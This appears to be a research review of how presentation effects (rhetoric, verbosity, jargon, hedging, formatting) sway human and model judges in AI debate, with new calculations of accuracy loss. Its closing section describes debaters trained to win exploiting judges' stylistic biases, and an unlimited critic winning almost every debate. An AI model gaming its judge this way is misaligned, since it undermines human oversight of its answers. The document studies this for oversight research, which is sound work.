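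The weighted rate shows whether a judge is confidently wrong, but it isn't an error rate. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, with an average confidence of 0.5 on those and 0.8 on the rest. Its override rate is 30%, but its weighted rate is only 21%, so subtracting a weighted rate from a debate gain makes no sense.

Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit from 30 to 300 words. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, it rose for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. They suggest that very short answers contain too little detail to identify the truth, while long ones give the wrong side more room for emotional appeals. Khan's debaters wrote speeches of about 100 words, which is within the range where most of these judges did best.

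Each side wrote once, without seeing the other's answer, so this was not a debate in the usual sense, despite the title. The truthful side could not challenge a false claim. In the lighthouse example, A would never get to quote the line about the sister's illness. The judges also had no verified quotations.

Neither override rate isolates the effect of tone. The experiment has no condition in which both sides write neutrally, so ordinary mistakes by weak judges count as successful persuasion. The persuasive model could also add false evidence. When asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, it answered "Absolutely not" and credited their "unique immune system". That invented explanation could sway a judge more than the emphatic opening does.

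### Emotional wording and 41 ways to persuade

Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in an emotional tone for the earlier CALM benchmark. When the better of two answers had the emotional tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 language models fell from 97% to 30%. When the worse answer had it, accuracy barely changed. The judges were clearly penalising something in the rewrite, but the 67-point fall can't be attributed to tone alone, because both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an angry or fearful rewrite may well harm.

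Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested emotional appeals and many other kinds of rhetoric on 14 judges, all models that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation attached to each answer.

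| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text with no specific content | 45.5% | 25.1% |

A plain explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 points, step-by-step reasoning by 13.8 and persuasive rewrites by 12.5. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so they had mostly become more willing to accept any answer. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

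The most useful comparison for presentation is between the step-by-step reasoning and its persuasive rewrites. The rewriting model had to keep the original evidence and make the answer more convincing, using one of 41 techniques at a time. On average, the rewrites made judges about one point less likely to accept an answer than the original reasoning did, whether the answer was right or wrong. The original reasoning lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 13.8 points. Even threats, which had the largest effect when the rewriting model could see the image, lowered it only slightly more, by 15.2 points. Negative emotional appeals lowered it by 13.5 points and positive ones by 9.1, the smallest effect of any technique.

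Cai and colleagues also had three models rate the amount of persuasive rhetoric in each explanation from 1 to 5. The ratings agreed closely with one another but didn't predict which techniques misled judges most. The correlation was between −0.04 and +0.04 for each model.

This null result is tentative, because with only 41 techniques the data are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. Average ratings ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0, so the study contains little strongly rhetorical text. The judges also disagreed about which techniques were most convincing, and averaging across judges can hide the effect of a technique that works on only some of them. The direct comparison with the plain reasoning is better evidence that rhetoric added little.

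### Whether plausible content does the work

Cai and colleagues' control conditions suggest that judges respond to reasons for the specific answer rather than to careful, fluent wording alone. Generic text that described a careful examination of the image, without mentioning anything in it, slightly increased rejections. When the researchers attached reasoning from another question, judges rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones. A coherent reason for the proposed answer often persuaded them, even when the picture contradicted it.

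Persuasion studies that compare an argument with no argument can wrongly attribute an effect of content to tone. So can studies that let a forceful writer invent evidence. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar on code and mathematics, where a one-sided defence led judges to agree with wrong solutions.

Even with the facts kept the same, Tapwal and colleagues found that assertive wording moved small judges by several points. EMBER's hedges also changed verdicts without changing the proposed answers. Hedging is on the border between wording and content, because "may have" makes a weaker claim than "did", but there is still a problem if judges penalise honest uncertainty and reward an opponent for leaving it out.

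How strongly a judge responds also depends on the model. Cai and colleagues found that explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points for the eight open models they tested, but by an average of only about 2 to 5 points for the six proprietary models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them. A large effect on a small judge is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a stronger one.

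In debate, both sides supply a plausible explanation, which should cancel much of the advantage of merely having one, provided both can find evidence that looks equally relevant. If only the wrong side has a convincing story, because the honest debater chose weak evidence or the true explanation is hard to follow, matching the two sides' tone won't fix the problem.

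## Rhetoric added to AI debates with known answers

Debate experiments usually give both sides the same instructions about style. Carro and colleagues, for example, told both debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic. Liu and colleagues added rhetoric to only one side of AI debates about detective stories, and human judges became 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose that side.

This is the most direct evidence on presentation effects within debate, but it has three weaknesses. The judges did barely better than guessing, the study kept only texts that had already swayed a model judge, and the opponent had no chance to answer the rhetoric.

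### Four stories and 68 debates

For *True Detective*, Del and Fishel (2022) collected 191 short mysteries from a puzzle website, each with a list of suspects and its author's solution. The site's users pick the right answer 47% of the time on average, compared with about 24% for guessing. The debates by Liu and colleagues use four of these stories, about a missing quarterback, a stolen necklace, a stolen briefcase and a stolen school trophy. In each debate, one side accuses the culprit and the other accuses the innocent suspect whom the site's users found most suspicious.

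In the necklace story, the thief is Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. He also went near the bedroom, but his coat was hanging in a closet at the time. Each debate has six turns. Both sides first recount facts that suit their case, then make their accusations, and finally rebut each other. The judge reads only the debate and so has less information than the debaters.

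Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- The verbose version is longer and includes additional supporting reasons.
- The anchoring version keeps returning to one fact from the opening and treats it as the standard for judging everything else.
- The fallacy version uses one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- The jargon version describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language. In one of the researchers' examples, a delay becomes a "downstream scheduling variance".

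They applied each of the four manipulations to the correct side and to the incorrect side, and wrote two versions each time. Each of the four stories therefore had 16 manipulated debates and one unmanipulated debate, for a total of 68.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and paid a small bonus for identifying the culprit. They excluded 31 people, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words per minute. Of the remaining 369, 72 judged an unmanipulated debate and 297 judged a manipulated one. Each person judged only one debate, so the verdicts are independent. The researchers registered their main hypothesis in advance but added the reading-speed limit later. The limit probably doesn't explain the result, because it removed so few people.

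### The size of the shift

Side A always speaks first. The statistical model is

log-odds that the judge picks side A = α + β*X*,

where *X* is +1 if side A has the rhetoric, −1 if side B has it, and 0 if neither does. A positive β means that rhetoric attracts votes. The estimates are α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so the model predicts that judges pick side A 69.3% of the time when it has the rhetoric and 52.0% when side B has it. By the conversion formula given earlier, the verdict shift is half of that difference, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

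The raw percentages lead to the same conclusion. Judges picked side A in 66.9% of the debates where side A had the rhetoric and in 49.7% of those where side B had it.

The debates without added rhetoric fit the model less well. Judges picked side A in 70.8% of them, slightly more often than when side A had the rhetoric. Compared with that baseline, judges picked side B 21 points more often when side B had the rhetoric, and side A 4 points less often when side A had it. This difference could be due to chance, since the baseline comes from only 72 people and has a margin of error of about 10 points. It is also possible that the 8.6-point average combines a large benefit for the second speaker with none for the first.

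None of the four manipulations had a significant effect by itself:

| Manipulation | Judges | Verdict shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | +11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | +9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | +7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | +7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

With so few judges per manipulation, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more. The differences between the four estimates are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.956), so the results don't show that verbosity works best.

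The pooled shift is nearly as large as the gain in accuracy, usually nine or ten points, that human judges get from debate compared with consultancy. However, the shift lowers accuracy only when the rhetoric is added to the wrong side.

### More than a change of wording

The verbose side's accusation included a second piece of evidence and an explanation of why it mattered, and its rebuttal gave a second reason to think the other suspect was innocent. A judge could reasonably find that side more convincing.

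Research on persuasion suggests that the added evidence could explain the whole 11-point shift for verbosity. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The typical choice had a correlation of about 0.10 with persuasiveness, or roughly ten points in an even contest between two answers. Giving more evidence had a correlation of 0.225, the second largest of the 30. At that correlation, the added evidence alone would be expected to produce a shift of more than 11 points.

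The fallacies also changed the reasoning, and anchoring changed which point received the most emphasis. Jargon comes closest to changing only the presentation, but its estimated shift of 7.2 points could easily be due to chance. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that this mixture of tactics influenced judges, but not that wording alone did.

### Rebuttals that ignore the rhetoric

Liu and colleagues left the opponent's text unchanged, so its rebuttal addresses the original planned accusation rather than the words the judge has just read.

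The researchers conclude that rhetoric can influence judgments even when the other side has an opportunity to respond. Their debates included rebuttals, but none of them responded to the added rhetoric. No debater could expose a false dilemma, translate the jargon into plain English or answer the verbose side's extra evidence.

An opponent who could respond might reduce the effect considerably, especially for fallacies and extra evidence, which contain claims to dispute. We can't determine from the experiment how large that reduction would be.

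### Verdicts close to chance

The published percentages imply that 190 of the 369 judges (51.5%) identified the culprit, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about the same with and without rhetoric because the rhetoric helped the right side as often as the wrong one.

The experiment had no consultancy condition and no judge-alone baseline, so it can't show how much debate improved accuracy, or whether people resist rhetoric better in a debate than when they hear a single advocate. Verdicts are easiest to shift when the two sides are evenly matched, so the same rhetoric would probably have had less effect in the reading tests, where 84% to 88% of verdicts in the successful human debates were correct.

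Some of the stories may not have a clear enough answer. Del and Fishel acknowledge that some of the mysteries may be ill-defined or unreasonably complicated. The solution to the briefcase story rules out one porter because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, which a master criminal supposedly wouldn't do. Only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts on this story got it right, but a judge who disagrees with the story's author about such a clue hasn't necessarily been misled.

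Speaking order may have mattered more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the difference could instead come from the stories, because the true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two.

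There are some signs that order mattered. Votes on the puzzle website suggest that the two pairs of stories were about equally difficult. The culprit received 84% and 53% of the guilty votes cast for the two suspects in the first pair, and 58% and 86% in the second. The six models that judged the unmanipulated debates did slightly better on the second pair, with 8 of 12 verdicts correct compared with 5 of 12 on the first. But the debates contain only part of each story's evidence, and the evidence selected may have favoured the true side more in some stories than in others. Showing each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their model judges, would have settled the question.

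Order can't explain the 8.6-point shift, because both the first and the second speaker had the rhetoric equally often.

### How the debates were selected

Before the human study, Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept a manipulated debate only if, compared with the models' verdicts on the unmanipulated version, at least one model moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away from it. They regenerated those that failed. Both sides also had to score at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality from a model judge, so very clumsy rhetoric was unlikely to pass.

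The researchers published each model's verdicts but didn't analyse the totals, so the model percentages in this table are new calculations from those verdicts. The figures for people are also new calculations, and the last two are approximate because they assume about half the judges saw the rhetoric on each side.

| Side with the rhetoric | Models' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% (13 of 24 verdicts) | 51% (37 of 72) |
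| Right side | 78% (150 of 192) | about 60% |
| Wrong side | 28% (53 of 192) | about 43% |

The models' verdict shift, calculated in the same way as the human result, is 25 points. The selection rule guarantees about 17 of those points, because it required at least one of the six verdicts to change in every debate. We therefore can't infer from these figures how far rhetoric would move these models in unselected debates.

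Some rewrites could also have passed by chance, without any real effect. Suppose three models favour each side in the unmanipulated debate, and each model changes its verdict at random 10% of the time. About 20% of ineffective rewrites would then pass on the first attempt, and the others would get another try.

The models varied widely in how often they changed their verdicts. GPT-5.4 identified the culprit in all four unmanipulated debates, but switched to the wrong side in 23 of the 32 debates where the rhetoric supported that side. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 4 of the 32 debates where the rhetoric supported the side it had originally rejected.

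This selection can't have created the human result by itself, because the 369 people weren't involved in it. But if people and models find similar things persuasive, the selection probably made the shift larger than it would have been with unselected rewrites. The selected debates may still show roughly what a debater could achieve by testing its arguments on a model judge first.

### Whether four stories are enough

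The confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points reflects the uncertainty from sampling people but not from sampling stories. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring differences between experimental materials can seriously bias the analysis. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) reports that the false-positive rate can then reach 100% as researchers add participants.

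The danger is smaller here because each story had rhetoric on one side as often as on the other, so an unusually easy or hard story can't produce a shift by itself. But the rhetoric may have worked much better in some stories than in others, and the statistical model doesn't account for this. If the true shift varied between stories with a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the interval for stories in general would be roughly −1 to 18 points.

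Variation on that scale is plausible. For 28 of the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the range of effects to expect in a new study included both positive and negative values. The experiment needs more stories, because having more judges read the same four wouldn't resolve this variation.

### Judges who noticed the rhetoric

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning style or reasoning that might sway a judge. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly named the side with the rhetoric, and only 11% also identified the type. Judges recognised verbosity most often, with 21% identifying both the side and the type, compared with about 8% for each of the other types.

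The 88 judges who correctly identified the side with the added rhetoric had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges of manipulated debates (p = 0.014). This could mean that noticing rhetoric helps people resist it. But judges were asked the question after they gave their verdict, so they may simply have called a side biased because they had already voted against it.

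The other answers support this second explanation. A further 76 judges reported bias but didn't name the side with the rhetoric. Subtracting the published figures shows that 61 of them, or 80%, had voted for that side. The 88 judges who correctly named the side with the rhetoric were about as accurate at finding the culprit as the rest, at 52% compared with 51%.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Judges who said they were familiar with the type of bias in their debate were just as likely as other judges to vote for the side using it.

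Judges who based their verdicts mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their reasoning. Most of this advantage came from the necklace story, where the heel marks point to the thief. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Across all the stories, when one side had the rhetoric, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose that side 69% of the time, so attention to physical evidence doesn't seem to have protected them from the rhetoric.

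## Converting a shift in verdicts into a loss of accuracy

The loss of accuracy from added rhetoric depends on how often the wrong side has the advantage, how close the contests are, and what the same rhetoric would do in the comparison condition. The 8.6-point shift in verdicts that Liu and colleagues found for added rhetoric therefore shouldn't be subtracted directly from debate's gain. These conversions don't appear in the studies, so all the losses, thresholds and converted shifts below are new calculations from the studies' figures.

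### From verdicts to accuracy

Suppose a judge decides 80 of 100 debates correctly when neither side has an advantage in presentation. A confident style adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the judge picks whichever side uses it. In the next 100 debates, only the wrong side uses the style in 70, and only the right side uses it in 30. The judge gets 70% of the first group right, which is 49 debates, and 90% of the second, which is 27. The total is 76, so the style has lowered the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

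In general, let *a* be the judge's accuracy without the style, Δ the verdict shift and *q* the wrong-side share. Then

accuracy = *q*(*a* − Δ) + (1 − *q*)(*a* + Δ) = *a* + Δ(1 − 2*q*).

If style is unrelated to truth, *q* is 0.5 and accuracy doesn't change. If only the wrong side has the advantage, *q* is 1 and accuracy falls by Δ. If only the right side has it, accuracy rises by Δ.

Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates fit this. People's accuracy was 51.5% overall, about 8.6 points higher when the right side used the rhetoric, and lower by about the same amount when the wrong side did.

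The formula assumes that one side has an advantage in every debate. If one side has an advantage in only a share *f* of debates, the change in accuracy is *f*Δ(1 − 2*q*). A 10-point shift that helps the wrong side in a quarter of debates, and never helps the right side, lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

An advantage also tends to disappear when both sides of a debate use the same style. In the simplest model, the judge's log-odds depend on the difference between the two sides' styles, so equal amounts cancel. The EMBER tests that hedged both answers are roughly consistent with this. Liu and colleagues can't test it for people, because none of their 68 debates had rhetoric on both sides.

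The cancelling may not be exact. If both debaters fill their arguments with jargon, the judge may understand less of the evidence, which would lower *a*. A style could also help a weak case more than a strong one, for example by hiding a lack of evidence.

### How one-sided the style must be

Debate's gain *G* disappears when Δ(2*q* − 1) reaches *G*, assuming for now that the comparison condition stays the same. Solving for *q* gives

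*q* = ½(1 + *G*/Δ).

If the answer is above 1, the shift can't erase the gain, however one-sided the style is. The table uses the estimate from Liu and colleagues and the two ends of its confidence interval. The 4-point gain is the climate result, the 10-point gain is the COVID-19 result, and 7 points is roughly how much the COVID-19 judges improved on their own earlier answers.

| Verdict shift | *q* that erases a 4-point gain | *q* that erases a 7-point gain | *q* that erases a 10-point gain |
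|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 points | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 8.6 points | 0.73 | 0.91 | Impossible |
| 14.2 points | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

At the best estimate of the effect, the wrong side would need the presentation advantage in nearly three-quarters of debates to erase a 4-point gain in accuracy. A 10-point gain would not disappear even if the wrong side had the advantage in every debate. At the top of the interval, however, even the 10-point gain could disappear.

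The realistic value of *q* is mostly unknown. For length it may be close to 0.5, since Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference in length between right and wrong arguments. For confident wording it could well be higher, because an honest debater sometimes has to hedge. Training debaters to win could also change it.

*q* is close to 1 in LLMBar, a benchmark for model judges. Each pair of answers in it has one that is clearly better and one with superficially appealing distractions. Soumik tested five judges on about 200 pairs, and they chose the better answer in 67% to 84% of them. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its score from 74% to 87%, a larger gain than people usually get from debate. But LLMBar has no matching set without the distractions, so we can't tell from these scores by how many points the distractions lowered accuracy.

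### Close contests and clear ones

The linear formula treats 8.6 points as the same loss for every judge. That is probably too pessimistic for accurate judges, because a small push seldom reverses a verdict when the evidence is clear. Log-odds offer a rough correction. Moving a judge from 50% to 58.6% takes a push of

ln(0.586/0.414) ≈ 0.35.

Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time, which is 1.66 in log-odds. If only the wrong side uses the rhetoric, the log-odds fall to 1.31 and accuracy falls to 78.8%, a loss of about 5 points. If only the right side uses it, accuracy rises to 88.1%, a gain of about 4 points. So a style unrelated to truth, which helps each side equally often, lowers accuracy by about half a point on average. This happens because, for a judge who is usually right, the same shift in log-odds lowers accuracy more than it raises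 it.

The next table applies the same shift in verdicts to four experiments with human judges. The ranges come from converting both ends of the confidence interval the same way.

| Experiment | Accuracy in debate | Gain over consultancy | Loss if only the wrong side has the rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 10 points | 5.2 points (1.6 to 9.5) |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 10 points | 4.2 points (1.3 to 7.6) |
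| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 70.1% | 10.1 points | 7.7 points (2.5 to 13.4) |
| Carro and colleagues, science | 57.6% | 8.9 points | 8.6 points (2.9 to 14.5) |

The gains in the reading tests look fairly safe. Those judges were accurate, so even the largest loss in the range is smaller than the gain. The gains in the science debates are the least secure, because the judges were close to guessing and the possible loss is almost as large as the gain.

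These losses could be too high or too low, because they are calculated from average accuracy, which can vary between questions and judges. Suppose a judge with an accuracy of 84% always gets 68 questions in 100 right and guesses on the other 32, with an even chance of being right. The rhetoric could then change verdicts only on those 32, and the loss would be 2.8 points instead of 5.2. Real judges differ somewhat in this way. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, each judge in the more accurate half was right at least 90% of the time, so rhetoric could lower the accuracy of the others by more.

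The detective stories also varied in difficulty, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% between stories. If some of those contests were lopsided, the push needed to produce an average shift of 8.6 points was somewhat larger than 0.35. A five-point loss is a reasonable but imprecise middle estimate for a judge who is right 84% of the time.

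Using several judges wouldn't necessarily help, although Carro and colleagues reported their highest human accuracy for votes weighted by confidence, which were right 45.8% of the time before debate and 65.3% after it. Voting cancels mistakes that judges make independently, but a persuasive style shifts all their verdicts in the same direction. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If the wrong side's rhetoric lowers each judge to 51.4%, the majority is right 52.1% of the time, so an individual loss of 8.6 points becomes a group loss of 12.7. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that majority voting among model judges was not a general solution, because their errors weren't independent.

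### The same style moves the comparison condition

Most comparisons of this kind subtract a presentation loss from debate and leave the baseline alone. But a consultant can use jargon or sound certain too. If *L*<sub>D</sub> is the accuracy that a style costs in debate and *L*<sub>C</sub> is what it costs in the comparison condition, then

new gain = *G* − (*L*<sub>D</sub> − *L*<sub>C</sub>).

A style that costs five points in both conditions leaves the gain unchanged, even though both sets of judges are now worse.

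The loss of accuracy probably differs between debate and consultancy, because every debate has an advocate for the wrong answer but only half of consultancies do. If only those advocates use the style, and it shifts verdicts by the same Δ in both protocols, accuracy falls by Δ in debate and by Δ/2 in consultancy. The gain from debate over consultancy then shrinks by Δ/2, half the amount found by simply subtracting Δ from the gain.

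The next table shows the loss of accuracy, on the linear scale, from a shift of 8.6 points for three comparison conditions. The calculation assumes that the shift is the same wherever there is an advocate.

| Comparison condition | Change in gain if only advocates of wrong answers use the style | Change in gain if every advocate uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −8.6 points | 0 |
| Consultancy, advocate wrong half the time | −4.3 points | 0 |
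| Open consultancy, advocate right 90% of the time | −7.7 points | −6.9 points |

Debate's gain shrinks in the last figure because the baseline, open consultancy, has improved. When every advocate is more persuasive, the judge in open consultancy trusts the advocate more often, and the advocate is usually right, so accuracy rises by 6.9 points. In debate, the effects of the more persuasive advocates cancel.

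Using log-odds for ordinary consultancy makes the result more favourable to debate. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right in 60% of the sessions where a human consultant argued for a wrong answer. A push of 0.35 in log-odds would lower that to about 51%. These sessions are half of all consultancies, so overall accuracy in consultancy would fall by 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 in debate. Debate's accuracy gain would drop from about ten points to nine.

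In the COVID-19 study, judges rejected a wrong consultant's answer only 37% of the time. The same presentation effect would lower accuracy by 4.0 points in consultancy and 7.7 in debate, reducing debate's advantage from ten points to about six. Debate also improved judges' accuracy by 6.9 points over their own earlier answers. No advocate could influence those earlier answers, so the full 7.7-point loss counts against this gain and would erase it.

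If every advocate uses the rhetoric, debate's gain over ordinary consultancy could even grow. In the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, the rhetoric would raise accuracy by about 3 points when the consultant is right and lower it by nearly 9 when the consultant is wrong, an average loss of 2.7 points. In debate, the two sides' effects would cancel out. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried stronger consultants. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges agreed with the stronger consultants more often and became less accurate. Stronger consultants find better arguments as well as wording them better, so this result doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

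This conversion assumes that presentation influences judges equally strongly in debate and consultancy, but none of the main debate experiments tested the same manipulation in both. Liu and colleagues ran no consultancies, and the studies that compared the two protocols didn't add a style to one side and measure the change in each.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people are easier to sway when they hear only one advocate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges changed their answer in 35% to 38% of consultancies and 24% to 28% of debates, depending on their prior beliefs. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched in about half of the sessions. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. These changes reflect everything the advocates wrote,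 including their evidence, but they make it plausible that style would also have more effect in consultancy than in debate.

Michael and colleagues' error tags come closest to a direct comparison. If none of the style-related tags overlap, style accounts for about four errors in 96 human consultancies, compared with about five in 154 human debates. Correcting all of them would raise accuracy by about four points in consultancy and three in debate, so debate's advantage would shrink by about one point. These counts are tiny, but they don't suggest that style hurts debate more than consultancy.

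### Style already in the reported gains

The published accuracies already include the effects of the debaters' style. Michael and colleagues let their human debaters choose their own style, so any mistakes that rhetoric caused judges to make are already part of the 16% error rate. Subtracting a presentation loss from a published accuracy gain therefore counts some of the harm twice, unless the loss comes from style beyond what the debaters already used.

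The case for deducting further from accuracy is clearest in the reading tests by Khan and colleagues, because the opposing speeches were closely matched and differed little in style. It is reasonable to start from their 88% accuracy and estimate how it would change if only the wrong side became wordier or more forceful.

### Effects and gains side by side

A few models have served as judges in both kinds of study, which allows a fairer comparison than pairing one model's gain with another's bias. Debate raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the reading test to 76%, 22 points above consultancy. If only the honest side hedged, the response to hedging that GPT-4 Turbo showed in EMBER would lower its accuracy on that test by about 11 points, half the gain. Qwen2.5-7B gained 19 points on the COVID-19 claims. It was also one of the five small judges tested by Tapwal and colleagues, and the largest shift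 from assertive wording in that study would lower its accuracy by about 10 points. Neither effect by itself would cancel the model's gain from debate.

Claude Sonnet 4 is much more vulnerable to the effects of presentation. It was only 2.4 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and Soumik measured a 34-point preference for markdown. If that preference carried over to debate and only the wrong side used markdown, Claude's accuracy would fall from 79% to about 42%. The preference probably wouldn't carry over in full, because a debate judge also has evidence to weigh.

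More capable model judges may be less susceptible to presentation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a bias score for generic padding on LLMBar of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. If the lower score meant a loss of 13 percentage points in accuracy, it would still be larger than many of the gains from debate for model judges.

The final table compares the main effects with a small and a large accuracy gain from debate. The gains are 4 and 10 points for people, and 5 and 20 points for models. The loss column converts each shift in verdicts into a loss of accuracy for a judge who is right 80% of the time. It gives the worst case for each estimate because it assumes that every debate has a one-sided style, that the style always favours the wrong side and that the comparison condition stays the same.

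"Could erase" means that the loss is within about a point of the gain, and "could reverse" means that the loss is clearly larger. The labels use the best estimates and ignore their considerable uncertainty. For padding, the conversion averages the log-odds changes from padding each answer. The original judges were choosing the clearer of two correct answers, so the estimate in that row is especially rough.

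| Judges | Presentation effect | Shift in an even contest (points) | Loss at 80% accuracy (points) | Against a small gain | Against a large gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Confidence: hedges or confident phrases, with a reference answer (EMBER) | About 0 | About 0 | Too small | Too small |
| People | Length: argument twice as long (Parrish and colleagues) | About 5 | 3 | Could erase | Too small |
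| People | Length: longer text with an added reason (Liu and colleagues) | 11.1 | 8 | Could reverse | Too small |
| People | Formatting: markdown, two annotators (Soumik) | 7 | 5 | Could erase | Too small |
| People | Tone: jargon (Liu and colleagues) | 7.2 | 5 | Could erase | Too small |
| People | All four kinds of rhetoric pooled (Liu and colleagues) | 8.6 | 6 | Could reverse | Too small |
| Models | Confidence: hedges on the right answer (EMBER) | 13 to 31 | 10 to 32 | Could reverse | Depends on the judge |
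| Models | Confidence: assertive wording, small models (Tapwal and colleagues) | 4 to 11 | 3 to 8 | Depends on the judge | Too small |
| Models | Confidence: the same, with evidence notes written first (Tapwal and colleagues) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | Too small | Too small |
| Models | Length: ordinary differences, per standard deviation (Norman and colleagues) | Up to 0.5 | Under 0.5 | Too small | Too small |
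| Models | Length: elaborated answers (Soumik) | −6 to +22 | −4 to +19 | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Models | Length: redundant padding on the right answer, 2026 models (Lukassen and colleagues) | 20 to 33 | 17 to 35 | Could reverse | Depends on the judge |
| Models | Formatting: markdown (Soumik) | 5 to 38 | 3 to 45 | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Models | Tone: persuasive rewrites compared with plain reasoning (Cai and colleagues) | About −1 | None | Too small | Too small |

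## What happens when debaters are optimised to win

Most of the presentation effects measured come from texts that researchers rewrote once. A debater rewarded for winning can try many versions and keep whatever works on its judge, so these effects could grow. In experiments from 2024, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Debate training in 2026 also kept a model judge reliable, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's text; without a limit, the critic won almost every debate.

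### Why rewards can enlarge a presentation effect

Suppose debater B, whose only evidence is the shaking hand, writes 16 drafts of the same argument, and a copy of the judge picks the most convincing one. The evidence is the same in every draft, so anything B gains comes from the wording. If the drafts' persuasiveness varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, a draft one standard deviation above average gains 5 percentage points in an even contest. The best of 16 gains about 9 points on average. Training can go further, because it can produce drafts the original model would almost never have written.

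Rewards also favour habits that work on every question. A debater needs new evidence for each question, but a judge that likes long answers probably likes them on most topics. Kenton and colleagues saw a sign of this in their 2026 training experiment, where models trained on a judge's verdicts kept more of their reward on new mathematics problems than a model trained with an answer checker. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are more alike across questions than mathematical skills are, though they don't fully understand the difference.

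Elasky and colleagues point out that what persuades a judge matches quality less closely as the work gets harder to inspect. Ordinary RLHF already has this problem. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, note that RLHF exploits people's preference for long answers, and that users often rate eloquent, well-formatted answers highly even when they are less helpful.

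An opponent could limit this effect by copying the style or exposing a lack of evidence, but copying doesn't work if only one role can use the style. In proposer–critic debate, the critic usually has to argue that the solution is wrong to win. If a style helps the critic in every debate, it helps the wrong side whenever the solution is right, so the share of debates in which it helps the wrong side equals the proposer's accuracy. A 10-point shift towards the critic would lower the judge's accuracy by 5 points if the proposer is right 75% of the time, and by 8 points if the proposer is right 90% of the time.

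### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each debater could choose from and whether it revised them after criticism. The debaters competed on 291 questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess, in which the expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

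1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The ratings reward persuasion whether or not the debater is right, because they depend only on which side the judge picked.

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Higher-rated debaters also had a larger advantage when defending the right answer. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues think accuracy fell with consultants because models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers, so optimisation has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

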